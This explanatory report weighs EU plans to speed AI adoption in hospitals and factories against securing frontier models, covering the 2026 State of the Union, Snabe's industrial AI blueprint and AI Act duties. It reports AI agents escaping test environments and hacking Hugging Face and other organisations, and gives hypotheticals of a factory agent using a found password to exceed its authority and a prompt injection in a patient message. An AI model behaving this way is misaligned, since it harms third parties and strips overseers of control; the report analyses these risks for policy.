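# Keeping the most capable AI models safe while their use in industry and healthcare is speeded up

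## What is being deployed and what has to be made safe

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, and other firms build products on them for offices, clinics and industrial plants. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted the leading AI companies to slow down, or "pace the frontier", a phrase she took from their chief executives. She also wanted AI to move "from the screen to the real economy and society", including into factories and hospitals.

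Her case for slowing down began with hacking. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, she warned that models now in development would allow attacks on a scale nobody had thought possible, and that adversaries would soon have them. She also worried about models that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She pointed to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had escaped the environments meant to contain them or had inserted malicious code. She said developers had been raising alarms since the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. She offered modest measures in response: an undated invitation to the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts, and joint work with Canada, the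 UK and others on evaluating models, early warning and security.

Von der Leyen was more concrete about adoption. In the opening pages of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she promised companies faster permits and less paperwork. She later argued that Europe could draw the greatest value from AI without building the leading models itself, because its industrial companies hold the data to train models for their own trades. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025. The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), promises initiatives in November for health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that on 30 November she received a blueprint for industrial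 AI, which her special envoy had brought forward from March because AI was moving so fast. That day she said innovation had to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not in years", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

The summary of the September speech joins the two demands in a single line: without addressing the risks, "we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities". Few people would object to that, but it is too general to give a hospital manager much guidance, and critics found other gaps. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Bram Vranken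 of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening the EU's digital rules.

The demands for faster adoption and for safe frontier models often concern different software. Von der Leyen's example in health was AI-supported mammography. The programs that read mammograms are usually specialised image models trained for that one job, and a slowdown in frontier development would barely affect them. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), its plan for getting firms and public bodies to use AI, lists "specialised small AI models" alongside general-purpose models and agents. The demands conflict when a hospital's software runs on a frontier model, since the hospital then depends on how well the developer has that model under control.

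### How far adoption has got

European firms today use AI mostly for office work rather than for treating patients or running machines. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, dated 8 October 2025, put use at 13.5% of EU businesses and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones. The figures come from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which covers enterprises with ten or more employees and counts a firm as a user if it has at least one of a list of technologies, from text mining to image recognition. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* that, according to the blueprint of November 2026, about one company in five uses AI, mainly for drafting text, marketing and administration.

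Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that average AI adoption in Europe rose between 2021 and 2025, with smaller firms behind larger ones in every country she considered. But the difference between 13.5% and a fifth measures that growth only if both figures are based on the same question. Other surveys use different questions. In the United States, 22% of firms told the Census Bureau in July 2026 that they were using AI. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives a much higher share for Europe's small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, but it covers a different group of firms and counts those "using AI and AM", which is a different category from AI alone.

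The Commission gave no percentage for healthcare. It called uptake "limited and uneven", and blamed a limited supply of good data, fragmented hospital IT, and a lack of AI skills and trust among staff. A single percentage would not help much, because a hospital that uses AI to dictate letters would count the same as one that uses it to rank patients.

### Who controls what

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many kinds of task and that firms can build into many kinds of product. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and which models qualify changes every few months. Under the Act, a provider is the organisation that develops a model or a product and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. There are usually two providers, one of the model and one of the product.

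A hospital that receives several hundred patient messages a day through its website might buy an assistant from a software firm, which has built it on a frontier model and pays the model's developer for access. For each message, the firm's software sends the model a request containing the firm's standing instructions, the patient's text, and a few items from the medical record, such as age, medicines and recent operations. The model returns an urgency level and a short draft summary. The message then goes into a queue for a nurse, with the most urgent first. The assistant does not make diagnoses or reply to messages.

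In a factory, another software firm gives the same model vibration and temperature readings from the pumps, along with the maintenance log and the parts catalogue, and has it look for machines that are about to break. This product is an agent, so it can open a work order, book a technician, order a bearing and, if the plant allows it, slow a pump down until somebody has looked at it. In the hospital a person reads the model's output before anything is done, but the factory agent may act before anyone reads its output.

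| | Who decides | Hospital assistant | Factory maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | The same model in both products | The same model in both products |
| Safeguards | The model's developer; the software firm can add its own | Refusals and filters meant for all customers | The same, plus any limits the firm builds around the agent's actions |
| Instructions | The software firm | What counts as urgent, and what to do in doubt | Which readings justify a work order |
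| Data | The software firm chooses the kind; the deployer supplies it | Messages and parts of the record | Sensor readings, logs, parts catalogue |
| Permissions | The deployer, within what the firm has built | Read some fields, write to one queue | Open orders, buy parts, perhaps change a pump's speed |
| Staff | The deployer | Nurses who read the queue | Technicians, and a supervisor who can overrule the agent |

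Hospitals receive AI models with training and safeguards already in place. The developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and decides when to replace it with a new version. A software firm that buys access over a network can test how the model behaves but can inspect little of how it came to behave that way, and the hospital can inspect even less. Von der Leyen said on 30 November that a Europe relying on foreign AI would find its progress "at the mercy of others", Yeni Şafak reported. She was talking about access to models, but relying on foreign AI also means relying on its developers for safeguards.

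The model's developer, for its part, does not know that after six in the evening one nurse covers the whole queue and reads only the top of it. None of the developer's laboratory tests would reveal this, and it may matter more to a patient than anything in the model's training.

The software firm stands between the model's developer and the hospital. It declares the product's intended purpose, meaning the use for which it sells the product, and that declaration determines whether and how product-safety law applies. The same code could be described as software that "ranks patient messages by clinical urgency" or software that "tidies the inbox". The model's developer may have declared no medical purpose. A hospital that connects a model to its own records and writes its own instructions takes on the software firm's role as well as its own.

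A buyer wants assurance from the others, meaning evidence, checked by someone, that a model or product is safe enough for a stated use. This is difficult because the evidence needed depends on the use. Evidence that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack gives some assurance, but it doesn't show the hospital whether the assistant can spot a medical emergency in a badly typed message.

### Three kinds of failure

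Ten days after a knee replacement, a patient writes to move a physiotherapy appointment and adds in the last line that one calf is swollen and sore, which can be a sign of a blood clot. The assistant ranks the message as routine and summarises it as a request to rebook. The product has made a mistake in its ordinary task, although nobody attacked the system and the model stayed within its job. The maintenance agent makes the same kind of mistake when it dismisses signs of a worn bearing as noise or stops a healthy pump.

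The software firm has the best chance of preventing this. It can test the assistant on past messages with known outcomes and write the instructions so that doubtful cases move up the queue. The hospital can try the product on its own messages before relying on it. The Commission calls this local validation, and its Apply AI Strategy includes plans for guidelines on it in healthcare. The hospital also decides how soon someone reads the messages at the bottom of the queue. Von der Leyen wanted AI to help her doctor, but she wanted no "robot to tell me whether I have cancer or not". The nurse is the human safeguard here, provided that she sees the message in time. The model's developer can help only in a general way, by supplying a model that reads messages better. Slowing frontier development would therefore not help this patient, although a newer model might.

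A model acting outside its authorised scope is a different problem. Suppose the maintenance agent is assigned to keep a line running but isn't authorised to change a pump's pressure limit. It finds an engineer's password in an old log entry, logs in and changes the limit. The change may be correct, but the factory's operators have lost control of who sets the pressure limits, and they may not find out until equipment fails.

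The obvious defence is to limit an agent's permissions, which the factory and its software firm control. An agent with no route to the control network cannot change a limit there. The hospital assistant can read only a few fields and write to one queue, so it can do little outside its task. But some of the agents that von der Leyen mentioned had escaped environments meant to contain them, and a hospital or factory will rarely be able to contain an agent better than an AI laboratory can. It therefore also matters whether the most capable models keep to limits they could get round. This depends largely on training and testing, which the model's developer controls.

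People can also misuse the model's capabilities. Someone with a stolen login might have the maintenance agent list every device on the plant's network. An attacker who has never heard of either product might use the same frontier model to write code that locks the hospital's records, whether or not the hospital has bought any AI. Von der Leyen put this danger first. The model's developer has most of the control over it, because the developer decides which requests the model refuses, which customers may use its hacking skills, and how well to guard the files that make up the model. The software firm can watch its accounts for strange requests. The hospital can only defend its network with ordinary measures such as patches, passwords and backups.

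The categories can overlap. A stranger could send the hospital a message containing an instruction telling the software to rank this message first and copy another patient's details into the summary. That is misuse, and if the model complies, it also exceeds its authorised scope. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, the software firm can keep other patients' details out of the request, and the nurse can notice that the summary looks odd.

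People who disagree about speed and safety tend to be thinking of different failures, at different stages between developer and user. Advocates of faster adoption believe hospitals and factories lose more by waiting than by using AI with sensible precautions, and they want simpler rules, shared data and funding for adoption. Others, including some heads of AI companies, want developers to control the most capable models before building or releasing stronger ones, because a hospital cannot compensate for a model that escapes its limits or gives an attacker the means to do harm. Those who favour regulating each use of AI want evidence on every product in the setting it is sold for, whichever model it runs on.

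## The case for faster adoption

Advocates of faster adoption point first to patients who already get too little care. Cardiovascular disease remains the leading cause of death and disability in Europe, according to *European initiative to accelerate AI uptake in cardiovascular care* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026), which describes a new EU-funded programme to tackle it with health data and AI. In *Health at a Glance: Europe 2024*, the OECD and the European Commission estimated that EU countries were short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives in 2022. Training takes at least three years for a nurse and about six for a doctor, so hiring cannot close the gap soon.

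Because of the shortage, AI should be compared with the care patients would get without it. In the hospital where one nurse covers the message queue after six, the patient with the swollen calf may wait until morning because the assistant ranked her message as routine. Without the assistant, the nurse would read messages in the order they arrived, and the patient might still wait until morning. Advocates complain, fairly, that the debate focuses on the errors software makes and neglects the harm that occurs without it, which nobody reports as an incident. But this favours the assistant only if it does better than the old queue, which somebody has to measure.

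Jim Hagemann Snabe makes a similar argument about other work. He chairs the supervisory board of the German industrial group Siemens and advises von der Leyen as special envoy for industrial AI. In an interview with the news agency dpa, published by Rhein-Zeitung as *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he said Europe should first use AI where workers are already scarce, such as in farming and lorry driving. He thought some of the jobs that robots could take over should perhaps never have been jobs for people.

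### Growth, dependence and practice

The economic argument rests on the industrial data that von der Leyen pointed to in September. A company that has run the same pumps for twenty years has records of every bearing that failed and the sensor readings beforehand. Snabe told the Financial Times that industrial applications built on such records would be worth more and cost less than large language models trained mostly on public data, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. He also thought the timing was good because AI could help with Europe's slow growth, lost competitiveness and ageing population. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen said that European companies already lead the world market in industrial automation. These are reasons to expect gains in Europe, but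 trials offer better evidence of how large the gains would be for a factory owner.

European leaders also fear dependence on foreign suppliers. Von der Leyen called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power", according to Yeni Şafak. A year earlier, the Commission had warned that other countries or groups could use such dependence as a weapon, as AFP reported in The Sun Malaysia's *EU pushes key sectors to adopt made-in-Europe AI with €1 billion funding*. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) presents findings from more than 100 experts, who expected frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. If they are right and Europe adopts late, it will have few suppliers of its own and little say over the terms it buys on.

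But faster adoption might deepen Europe's dependence on American models for some years before European suppliers could reduce it. A hospital that wants an assistant within months will probably buy one that runs on an American model, because those products are already on sale. Virkkunen told reporters that companies should favour European solutions where possible, but admitted that it would not always be possible.

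Another argument is that organisations learn to use AI by using it. The German and French employers' federations, BDI and MEDEF (2025), describe a "last-mile" gap between AI research and firms' everyday use of it. They think the main barrier is people's ability to fit AI into their work. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' messages would find out in the first month things about its own patients and staff that it could not learn from reports, such as that patients leave the urgent symptom until the last line, or that nurses stop reading the full message once they trust the summary. However, the federations propose an AI skills programme, so their evidence supports training staff at least as much as buying software sooner.

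### Snabe's blueprint

Snabe turned this case into a programme in *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*, the blueprint he gave von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. He proposes ten initiatives. Six cover sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four cover the underlying technology, which he divides into AI models, governance, energy and computing power, and semiconductors. Each has a goal for 2030 and steps to start now. EUbusiness reports that the steps should bring progress within 12 months, while ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months.

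Snabe wants to move the health system from treating disease towards preventing it, with more personalised medicine and AI supporting doctors, according to Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. Neither Key4biz nor ABC Color reports a figure for these aims, and without one it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether Europe has achieved them.

The manufacturing goal is easier to check. By 2030, large engineering companies should routinely use European-controlled industrial models and agents that design products and run production autonomously, and smaller firms should get help to do the same. The factory's maintenance agent, which orders bearings, would be a modest example. An agent that runs production has far more permissions, so a mistake or a breach of its limits could do more damage.

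The firmest figures concern driverless vehicles, computing capacity and investment rather than hospitals and factories. ABC Color reports an ambition for 7% of Europeans to use driverless vehicles in 2030, and for Europe to hold 15% of the world's computing capacity for AI, up from less than 5% today. Because the world total is growing too, Europe would have to expand its own capacity far more than threefold. Key4biz cites figures from the blueprint showing that Europe attracted only 5–6% of the world's private investment in AI in the previous year.

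Snabe does not want Europe to make an all-out effort to catch up with American and Chinese developers. He has more confidence in models built for particular industries and in "world models", which simulate how physical surroundings behave, but he also wants stronger European frontier models for research and cybersecurity.

Snabe names four conditions, or "enablers", for all this:

- **Simpler rules.** Mediafax gives the example of a single set of rules for self-driving vehicles in all 27 member states.
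- **Data sharing.** Companies would pool industrial data under clear rules. Snabe also wants the law to make plainer which personal data developers may use.
- **Certification of AI models.** He wants it to go faster. How it would work, and who would stand behind the certificate, he leaves mostly to the EU's institutions.
- **Finance.** Public money would go where the risk is high, the returns are distant or the benefit is strategic, and would draw in private capital.

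Snabe's plan for health needs patients' records, and data sharing may be the hardest part to persuade them to accept. In a YouGov poll of Germans that dpa reported alongside its interview, 29% trusted companies such as Google and OpenAI to protect personal data and 66% did not. A campaign alliance critical of big technology companies commissioned the poll, and the question was about American firms rather than hospitals, so it is weak evidence of whether Germans would share scans with a European research network.

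The blueprint is advice and does not bind the Commission. Anyone may comment on it until 22 January 2027. The Commission will take stock in March 2027, when Key4biz also expects Snabe's full report. His unpaid appointment runs until the end of that month.

Some critics doubt that Snabe should be giving this advice. Siemens campaigns for simpler EU rules and does business in several of the fields he covers, and he says he owns shares in an American AI company. After a complaint from LobbyControl, a German transparency group, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that was still under way in December 2026. Snabe denies a conflict of interest and has suspended several outside roles, including a seat on an advisory board at Google Cloud. The Commission says it assessed his interests, but it has not published how or with what result, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick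 triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. None of this makes his arguments wrong, but his call for simpler rules in particular needs support from people with less to gain from them.

### What the Commission already pays for

The European Commission launched its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025 without waiting for the blueprint. The strategy has about €1 billion in funding, which Euronews (2025) reports will come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out $1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025) notes that the Commission hoped governments and companies would add to it. The Commission's factsheet lists eleven sectors, including healthcare, culture and the public sector. Shared equally, the money would give each sector about €90 million, which is very little for hospitals across the EU.

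The health flagship is a European network of screening centres that use AI to find disease earlier. The cardiovascular programme, which began in October 2026 with EU4Health funding, also pools data and expertise across borders. In manufacturing, the Commission supports developing AI agents. By 2026 it had earmarked the full €1 billion for funding calls, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. Earmarking is an early stage, so hospitals will see the results later.

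The strategy places no new legal duties on hospitals or factories. Its best-known phrase, "AI first", means only that the Commission encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, and to weigh the risks along with the benefits. A hospital board worried about its evening message queue would consider the AI assistant as well as the cost of a second nurse, and could still choose the nurse.

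The Commission will use an AI Observatory to follow trends and effects in each sector, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Commission's main target is for 75% of businesses to use AI by 2030.

### The American and Chinese programmes

The Trump administration makes much the same diagnosis. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House named slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as the bottleneck to benefiting from AI. It said healthcare was especially slow, and blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. To encourage a "try-first" culture, it proposed regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes or adapts rules for a limited time and scope. Participating firms would share their data and results openly. It also asked the government's standards institute to bring together industry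 and researchers in fields such as healthcare and energy to develop AI standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

The same plan deals with frontier models separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is to evaluate them with their developers for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House also called for research into how models work and how to control them. But a hospital does not have to wait for the center's evaluations before it buys a product, so adoption can go ahead while federal experts look for the worst dangers.

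In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the large public health insurance programmes and oversees medical research and drug regulation, published an AI strategy that mostly covers its own use of AI. The department told its agencies that by April 2026 every "high-impact" system, such as one that affects someone's access to a public service, must meet minimum practices, including testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human oversight. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system. The rule does not cover private hospitals, although the Food and Drug Administration still regulates any of their products that count as medical devices.

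Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The administration still refuses to slow frontier development, even though heads of American AI companies have since asked for a slower pace. It argues that China will not wait. People who hold this view think a pause in the United States would deny patients and factories the benefits of AI without sparing anybody the dangers, because another country would build the same models.

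In its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set an ambitious target for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The National Health Commission then called for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment almost everywhere in primary care by 2030, and for most larger hospitals to use it to help read scans. A penetration rate can mean several things, and counting phones with AI assistants reveals little about how clinics work. The figures are most useful for showing local officials what the government expects of them.

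### Does existing law already cover the risks?

Many advocates believe hospitals and factories can adopt AI faster because sector law already protects people. If the software firm sells its assistant to rank patients by clinical urgency, the product will very probably count as a medical device in the EU. The firm must then show evidence that the product works, manage its risks and watch for harm after sale. In the factory, machinery law governs the pump and its safety functions, and the employer must keep workers safe whatever software it buys. MedTech Europe, the trade association of medical device makers, has argued that applying the AI Act's high-risk duties on top of medical device law produces two sets of paperwork for the same product. The Commission moved towards that view in December 2025, proposing that those duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. The EU has separately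 postponed its high-risk rules.

This argument has some merit. A medical device regulator understands the consequences of a missed blood clot, and a factory inspector understands the consequences of a pump exceeding its pressure limit. Both can demand evidence about these failures without a new theory of AI. If a second law requires the same tests in a different format, a small firm may pay consultants with money it could have spent on testing.

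Sector law works best against mistakes a product makes in its ordinary task. A firm that sells its assistant for "tidying the inbox" may avoid the medical device rules, and those rules do little to constrain the developer of the underlying model or criminals who misuse it. People who say existing law is enough are right about much of the risk to an individual patient, but the dangers von der Leyen put first in September fall largely outside that law.

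The adoption programmes divide the work of safety in different ways:

| Programme | Safety measures it contains | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI blueprint (EU) | A principle that AI must preserve human agency; certification of models; tools that let firms control and replace the models and agents they use | Turning the advice into rules; safeguards inside foreign frontier models |
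| Apply AI Strategy (EU) | Encouragement to weigh risks; planned guidelines for hospitals on testing AI locally | Binding duties, which come from the AI Act and sector law |
| AI Action Plan (US) | Federal evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks; standards for particular sectors; research on control | Approval of products; safeguards on the models, which developers choose |
| Health department strategy (US) | Minimum practices for the department's own high-impact systems | AI in private hospitals |
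| AI Plus (China) | Calls for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Detailed duties, which ministries and existing AI rules set |

The governance layer in Snabe's blueprint deserves more attention than it has had. He wants companies to see and control which models and agents they use, and to be able to change components without being tied to one supplier. That would help the factory if its model's developer had to withdraw a version at short notice. Switching is harder than it sounds, because the factory would need to know that the maintenance agent still behaves properly on the replacement model.

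### Benefits first, checks later

Critics say these programmes take the benefits for granted and leave the checks until later. The targets give this criticism some support, because the Commission counts businesses that use AI, the State Council counts devices and applications, and Snabe counts computing capacity and passengers in driverless vehicles. None of these figures would show whether fewer patients with blood clots waited until morning, and a firm that kept paying for an AI tool it found useless would still count towards the Commission's 75% target.

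Isabelle Barthès of industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing and energy unions, said that AI's effects on workers and production depend on how companies introduce it. She said they can use it to support workers, or to monitor them and add to the pressure. She wanted a guarantee, which companies would have to honour, that people stay in command. Snabe agrees that AI must preserve human agency, but he states this as a principle in an advisory document. According to Key4biz, he also proposes retraining, safety nets and changes to tax and welfare before automation spreads.

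Advocates answer that nobody can prove the benefits without using the product. A laboratory test cannot show how a nurse will behave at the end of a long shift, so somebody has to try the assistant in a working hospital. They add that delay also harms people, and that device law and human supervision place substantial checks on adoption. Snabe goes further and counts Europe's "focus on safety and people" among its advantages, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). On this view, customers will prefer industrial AI they can trust, and European firms will profit from being careful.

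The answer is convincing for products such as the hospital assistant, where the first users can measure the results and stop if they are poor. The American proposal for trials with shared results comes closest to this approach. A hospital that adopts the assistant could record how long urgent messages waited before and after, check a sample of the messages ranked as routine, and publish what it finds. It would need to start recording waiting times before the software arrives to have a baseline for comparison.

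Learning by use works much less well for a frontier model that might exceed its authority or help an attacker. A thousand days of hospital use without an incident would be little evidence of how the model would behave with wider permissions, or if someone tried to misuse it. A serious failure could reach many users at once, including people who had no part in the trial.

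## The case for securing the most capable models first

Thousands of products can run on one frontier model. The hospital's message assistant and the factory's maintenance agent use the same one, perhaps along with a bank's help desk and the assistants of several hundred other hospitals. If a software firm writes poor instructions, only its own customers suffer, but a fault in the model may affect every product built on it. If the developer switches all its customers to a faulty new model at once, those products may all start failing in the same week.

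The hospital and the software firm cannot see far inside the model, so only the developer can repair it. If they rewrite the instructions or add a filter, they may hide the fault without removing it. There are also so few developers that a small team of regulators can hope to know them all well, which would be impossible with Europe's hospitals.

The EU's AI Act is based on the same reasoning. It sets special rules for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers harm that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

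The case for securing the most capable models first does not imply that every fault in them is a disaster. Repairs to a shared model spread to the products built on it, just as faults do, and an odd summary in a hospital does less harm than a stopped pump in a factory. Few people who make this case want hospitals to switch off the AI tools they already use. Securing the models first delays adoption mainly when a hospital is waiting for a product that needs the next model.

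### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this case rested heavily on laboratory tests and forecasts. That changed between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI had not planned the attack. According to its technical report, it established on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

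Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes this to a configuration error at Irregular, which ran tests for Anthropic. The model had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until 30 July.

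In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, cited losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at these two companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The targets included European, Australian and American websites. In Australia an agent reached the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which had not deployed the model.

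The Medicare case matters most for healthcare. A hospital board can refuse to buy the message assistant, and a medical device regulator can refuse to approve it, but neither decision would keep out an agent that has escaped from someone else's test, and only the developer could have prevented the escape.

The two best-documented cases are weaker evidence about products in ordinary use. Both happened in tests where the developer had given its agents hacking tasks, often with some safeguards off, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. A hospital assistant with access to one queue isn't given hacking tasks or the tools for them. The cases do show that two of the best-resourced AI companies failed to contain their own agents, and that at least one of them found out after the victim did.

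### Hospitals as targets

Hackers were already a serious problem for hospitals before frontier models could help with attacks. *Cybersecurity in the healthcare sector* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, counts 351 significant attacks on healthcare facilities worldwide between 2022 and 2025. According to an opinion piece in The Progressive, the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American billing and technology firm, affected about 193 million people by disrupting payments and care. That attack did not require a frontier model, but it shows what can happen when much of a health system depends on one supplier.

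AI may make cyberattacks cheaper. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models can produce working attack code in minutes or hours, while a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. If she is right, groups that couldn't afford such a vulnerability will be able to use one against a district hospital. The hospital may still need weeks to install a patch, because it can't take its scanners and record systems out of service whenever it likes.

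No one has counted how many attacks on hospitals involved AI, so the size of the change is a guess. In November 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that cyberattacks on refrigeration at supermarkets and blood banks had had no significant effect on food safety or public health, according to dnoticias.pt's *Ataques híbridos a supermercados e bancos de sangue devem servir de "alerta"* (2026), which mentions no role for AI. Some of the refrigeration units were needlessly exposed to the internet, ran old software or had weak passwords. She added that existing EU directives could have prevented some of the incidents if member states had applied them fully. Securing frontier models would not have fixed these weaknesses, but AI attackers that cost little to run and can work continuously are likely to exploit them, since Anthropic described the techniques its models had used as relatively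 simple, KultureGeek reports.

In August 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, an American non-profit founded by clinicians, set up a work group on defending hospitals against frontier models and using the same models for defence. According to The NonProfit Times' *Clinicians Focus On Responsible Health AI* (2026), nearly 100 members from health systems, insurers and technology companies were to write practical playbooks on both by the end of the year. A small hospital with two IT staff will have trouble carrying out a playbook, so it will depend more on what developers stop their models from doing.

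### What the EU requires of these developers

The AI Act imposes extra duties on the providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group when its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, in the wording that ai-act-law.eu gives. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model by multiplying three figures: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text, and six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about

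6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it just over the line.

This measure has the advantage of being known early, because a developer must reserve the computers before training begins. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces, gives the provider two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

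But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do. The Act therefore lets the provider of a model above the threshold try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* provides for changing the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability tests. These rules don't cover a program that only reads mammograms, however well it reads them, because it is not a general-purpose model.

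Article 55 then sets out four duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises them, and RGPD's *Article 55* gives the legal wording.

| Duty | What the model's developer must do | What a hospital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Evidence on dangerous capabilities, though little on how the model ranks patients |
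| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use | Safeguards that the hospital could not build itself |
| Incident reporting | Document serious incidents and report them | A regulator that may notice a fault shared by many products |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on | Less chance that a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards |

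The Act does not specify how much testing or mitigation is enough. Most of the providers concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so a provider that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Code's Safety and Security chapter works. The chapter singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

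Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a framework that divides each danger into tiers based on what a model can measurably do. At least one tier must be higher than any current model has reached, and the developer estimates when its models might reach it. The developer also names the points that trigger further tests, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. This is meant to settle the safeguards before anyone has a finished product to sell.

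The chapter also gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of fault, which should encourage developers to send one early. But a deadline can only help once the developer knows what has happened, and in July Hugging Face noticed the incident before the developer did.

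Some American states have similar rules. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. China already requires safety assessments before a company releases many generative AI services to the public, but Zhang and colleagues find that the rules deal mostly with harmful content and security flaws. They recommend that China, too, require developers to adopt frameworks with capability thresholds.

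### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness notes. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model for its own tests, and can require a developer to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled, which would cut off hospitals that rely on it as well as attackers. In its guidance on these powers, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

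The Office also opened a confidential channel for firms that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The software firm behind the hospital assistant could use it to report the model's developer. This partly answers the complaint that nobody below the developer can do anything about a bad model, though the firm would be reporting a supplier it cannot easily replace.

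In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were less simple than that suggests.

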